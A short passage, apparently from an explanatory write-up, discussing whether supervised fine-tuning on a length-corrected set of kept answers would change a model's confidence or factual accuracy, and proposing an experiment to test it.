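The second theorem also applies to supervised fine-tuning, because it needs only measurements of the models before and after the correction. But the paper's training experiment used reinforcement learning, and its best-of-n tests selected answers without training a model on them. We don't know whether fine-tuning on a length-corrected kept set would make a model more confident or less accurate. The effect may well be smaller than in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers and so can move toward short, confident ones that it rarely wrote at first.

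To find out, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on each of the two kept sets, with the same number of examples, and ask both copies the same trivia questions. Comparing the kept sets alone wouldn't be enough, because in the experiments with warmer replies, fine-tuning made models less accurate on factual questions even though the rewriter had instructions to preserve every fact.
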